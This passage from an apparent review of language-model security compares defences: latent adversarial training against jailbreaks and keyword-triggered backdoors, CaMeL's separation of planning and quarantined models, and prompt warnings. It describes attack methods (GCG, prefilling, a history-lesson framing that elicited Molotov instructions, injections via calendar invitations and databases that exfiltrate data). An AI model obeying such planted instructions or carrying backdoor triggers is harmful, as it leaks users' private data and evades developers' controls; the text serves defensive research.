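| PAIR, where another model rewrites the prompt | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling, where the attacker starts the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient search for tokens | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

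Training used none of these jailbreak texts, so the protection carried over from activations to real inputs. Ordinary performance changed little. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Its training took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, took about 6,600 times as much on a similar model.

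The Llama-3 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the deeper changes from that of the embedding attacks. On Llama-2, where Sheshadri and colleagues also tried embedding attacks alone, the combination was the most robust on average. They could still get the Llama-3 model to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail by asking about it as part of a school history lesson, which needed no gradients or repeated search.

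Their trojan experiment comes closer to the factoring problem, because the defender knew roughly what the harmful response would look like but not what would trigger it. They took five models in which other researchers had planted a keyword that switched off harmless behaviour. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, had little effect in most cases, but adding targeted LAT worked much better. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", a separate model's safety rating of the responses was −7.0 before training, −1.3 after preference training alone and 2.8 when LAT was added.

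Sheshadri and colleagues' results don't fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem of hidden triggers. With LAT but no trigger, the SpyL4bb model scored 3.9, so the keyword still made its responses somewhat worse. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the scores were 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it. The triggers were also single keywords in models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and nobody had designed them to withstand changes to the activations.

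They also used LAT to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and computer attacks. An attacker who retrained the model on just two examples recovered about 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% without LAT. Much of the knowledge probably remained in the model but was harder to recover.

### Later work on latent training

LAT can still depend on knowledge of the attack when developers use it against a specific threat. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) presents an attack that blends a model's internal representations of a harmful request and a harmless one, then trains a defence against that same blending. The method recalculates the activations as the weights change, so the model never trains on outdated ones. But the evaluation covers only resistance to the blending attack, not resistance to other attacks or whether the model remains useful on ordinary tasks.

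*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how LAT changes the way a model handles refusals internally. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a version that avoids updating all the weights, to reduce the compute needed. A developer could then try more layers and limits, but would still need some way of choosing between them.

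*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the work by Sheshadri and colleagues among robustness methods that need further development. It also notes that testers regularly miss failures before deployment. This gives developers good reason to want a defence that doesn't depend on what testers find, but makes it hard to check whether such a defence worked. Nasr and colleagues defeated Circuit Breakers, which, like LAT, works on activations, so LAT would need to withstand a similarly persistent attacker before a developer could rely on it.

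### Restricting what a fooled agent can do

The other approach assumes that an attacker may fool the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced one such system, CaMeL. With CaMeL, text from an untrusted source cannot determine which actions the agent takes, however persuasive the text is.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two language models with different privileges. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to carry it out. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content, and can only return values for the program to use. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

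Suppose the user asks the email assistant to tell everyone from last week's meetings about a vacation. The planning model might write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch last week's calendar entries.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the participants' addresses.
3. Send the vacation message to those addresses.

If a calendar invitation from a stranger contains an order to forward invoices, the order never reaches the planning model. The quarantined model may read the order and even be misled by it, but it has no tool for opening or sending invoices, and the program contains no step that does either. The developer didn't have to predict the wording of the attack, or even that it would come through the calendar.

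The attacker can still influence values. The order might cause the quarantined model to add the attacker's address to the list of participants, and the assistant would then tell the attacker about the vacation. Willison's two models alone wouldn't stop this. CaMeL therefore gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against the developer's policies. For example, a policy could require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to an address from a stranger's invitation.

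*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this design mathematically and proves noninterference, which roughly means that changing untrusted inputs can't change a result that depends only on trusted ones. In its example, an agent replies to an email that contains a planted instruction. The planning model writes the program before the agent reads any email, so the instruction can't change the subject or body of the reply. But the recipient's address comes from the email, so the developer still needs a policy for it. Unlike a low attack success rate, the proof doesn't depend on how many attacks somebody tried. It assumes that the real software follows the mathematical model and that the developer has labelled the sources correctly.

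The same separation prevents some legitimate tasks. If the user says "do whatever Anna's email asks", the planning model can't write the right steps without reading the email, and reading it would remove the protection. An agent that works through screenshots has a similar problem, because its next click often depends on what is on the screen. A developer can let the agent ask the user for permission in such cases, but frequent requests make the agent less useful, and people may start approving them without looking.

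A strict policy can also stop a task partway through, because CaMeL checks its policies just before each tool call. The assistant might cancel a hotel booking and then be blocked from making the new one. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal way of stating which events must or must not follow one another, so developers can check such requirements before the program runs.

### What the separation leaves open

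CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions much better than the accuracy of what the agent reads. If the user asks for a summary of a contract, an attacker who can edit the contract can still make the summary false. If a task includes paying a supplier, a false account number can redirect the money unless a policy checks it. CaMeL also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

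Attacks can also succeed in systems with several agents, even when each agent uses CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants an instruction in a database. The agent that reads the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat the text as untrusted data. But the tag marking it as untrusted is lost when the text passes to the email agent, whose planning model treats it as an instruction and sends private information to the attacker. To prevent this, a developer has to preserve the tags across every connection between agents, including connections to agents that somebody else runs.

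Other systems enforce similar boundaries. According to *CARI* (2026), FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity label data as it moves through an agent, Progent lets developers program which tools an agent may use, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions separately. These are all forms of least privilege, the security principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could be allowed to read the whole internet but write to only a few sites. A human programmer couldn't easily work under such limits because they do a wider range of tasks.

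### Combining training with a warning

Developers can also combine a trained model with a much simpler protection. Shi and colleagues tried adding a warning against revealing private information, the same one they had used to produce safe training responses. The table shows how often TAP could steal a passport number through a calendar event.

| Model | No warning (%) | With the warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
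| Gemini 2.0, without adversarial training against these attacks | 100 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5, with adversarial training | 94.6 | 6.2 |

The warning accounted for most of the protection. Training alone made little difference, but with the warning, the trained model's rate was about two fifths lower. The two models also differ in other ways, so training may not explain all of that gap.

The position of the warning seems to have mattered. Shi and colleagues placed it at the end of the prompt, after the retrieved text. Another defence put a description of prompt injections and some examples before the retrieved text, and was only marginally successful even against attacks that weren't adapted to it.

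The warning works partly because it names what the attacker wants. It would not obviously stop an order to delete files or mark an urgent email as read. It also forbids some legitimate sharing of data, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent at the user's request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suspect that the warning works better in their simple tests than against attacks that chain several actions.

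They recommend using system defences such as CaMeL alongside adversarial training, and the two cover different weaknesses. CaMeL can stop an injected instruction from adding a new action, while an adversarially trained model is less likely to return a false address for an action the user requested. With both in place, an attacker would have to fool the model and also find something harmful that CaMeL's policies allow.

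### What each defence needs to know

All of these defences still depend on what the developer knows, but mistakes in that knowledge show up in different ways. If a developer leaves an attack out of training, nothing looks wrong until somebody uses that attack. If a policy blocks every action not on a list, and the developer leaves out a legitimate one, the user's task fails and somebody is likely to notice. If the policy permits too much, there is no failed task to reveal the mistake.

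| Defence | What the developer must specify | What can remain unknown | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Attacks, or the limits and goals of a search for them | The exact text or image | An attack falls outside the examples or the search |
| Untargeted LAT | Correct behaviour, which layers to alter and by how much | The inputs that cause a failure, and the harm | The failure needs a larger change or a different layer |
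| Targeted LAT | Examples of harmful behaviour, as well as layers and limits | The trigger or the wording of a jailbreak | The model causes a harm of another kind |
| Warning in the prompt | The action to forbid | The attack's wording | The attacker wants something else, or the user needs the forbidden action |
| CaMeL | Trusted sources, assets to protect and permitted actions | The attack's wording and how it persuades | The attacker falsifies a value, or misuses a permitted action |
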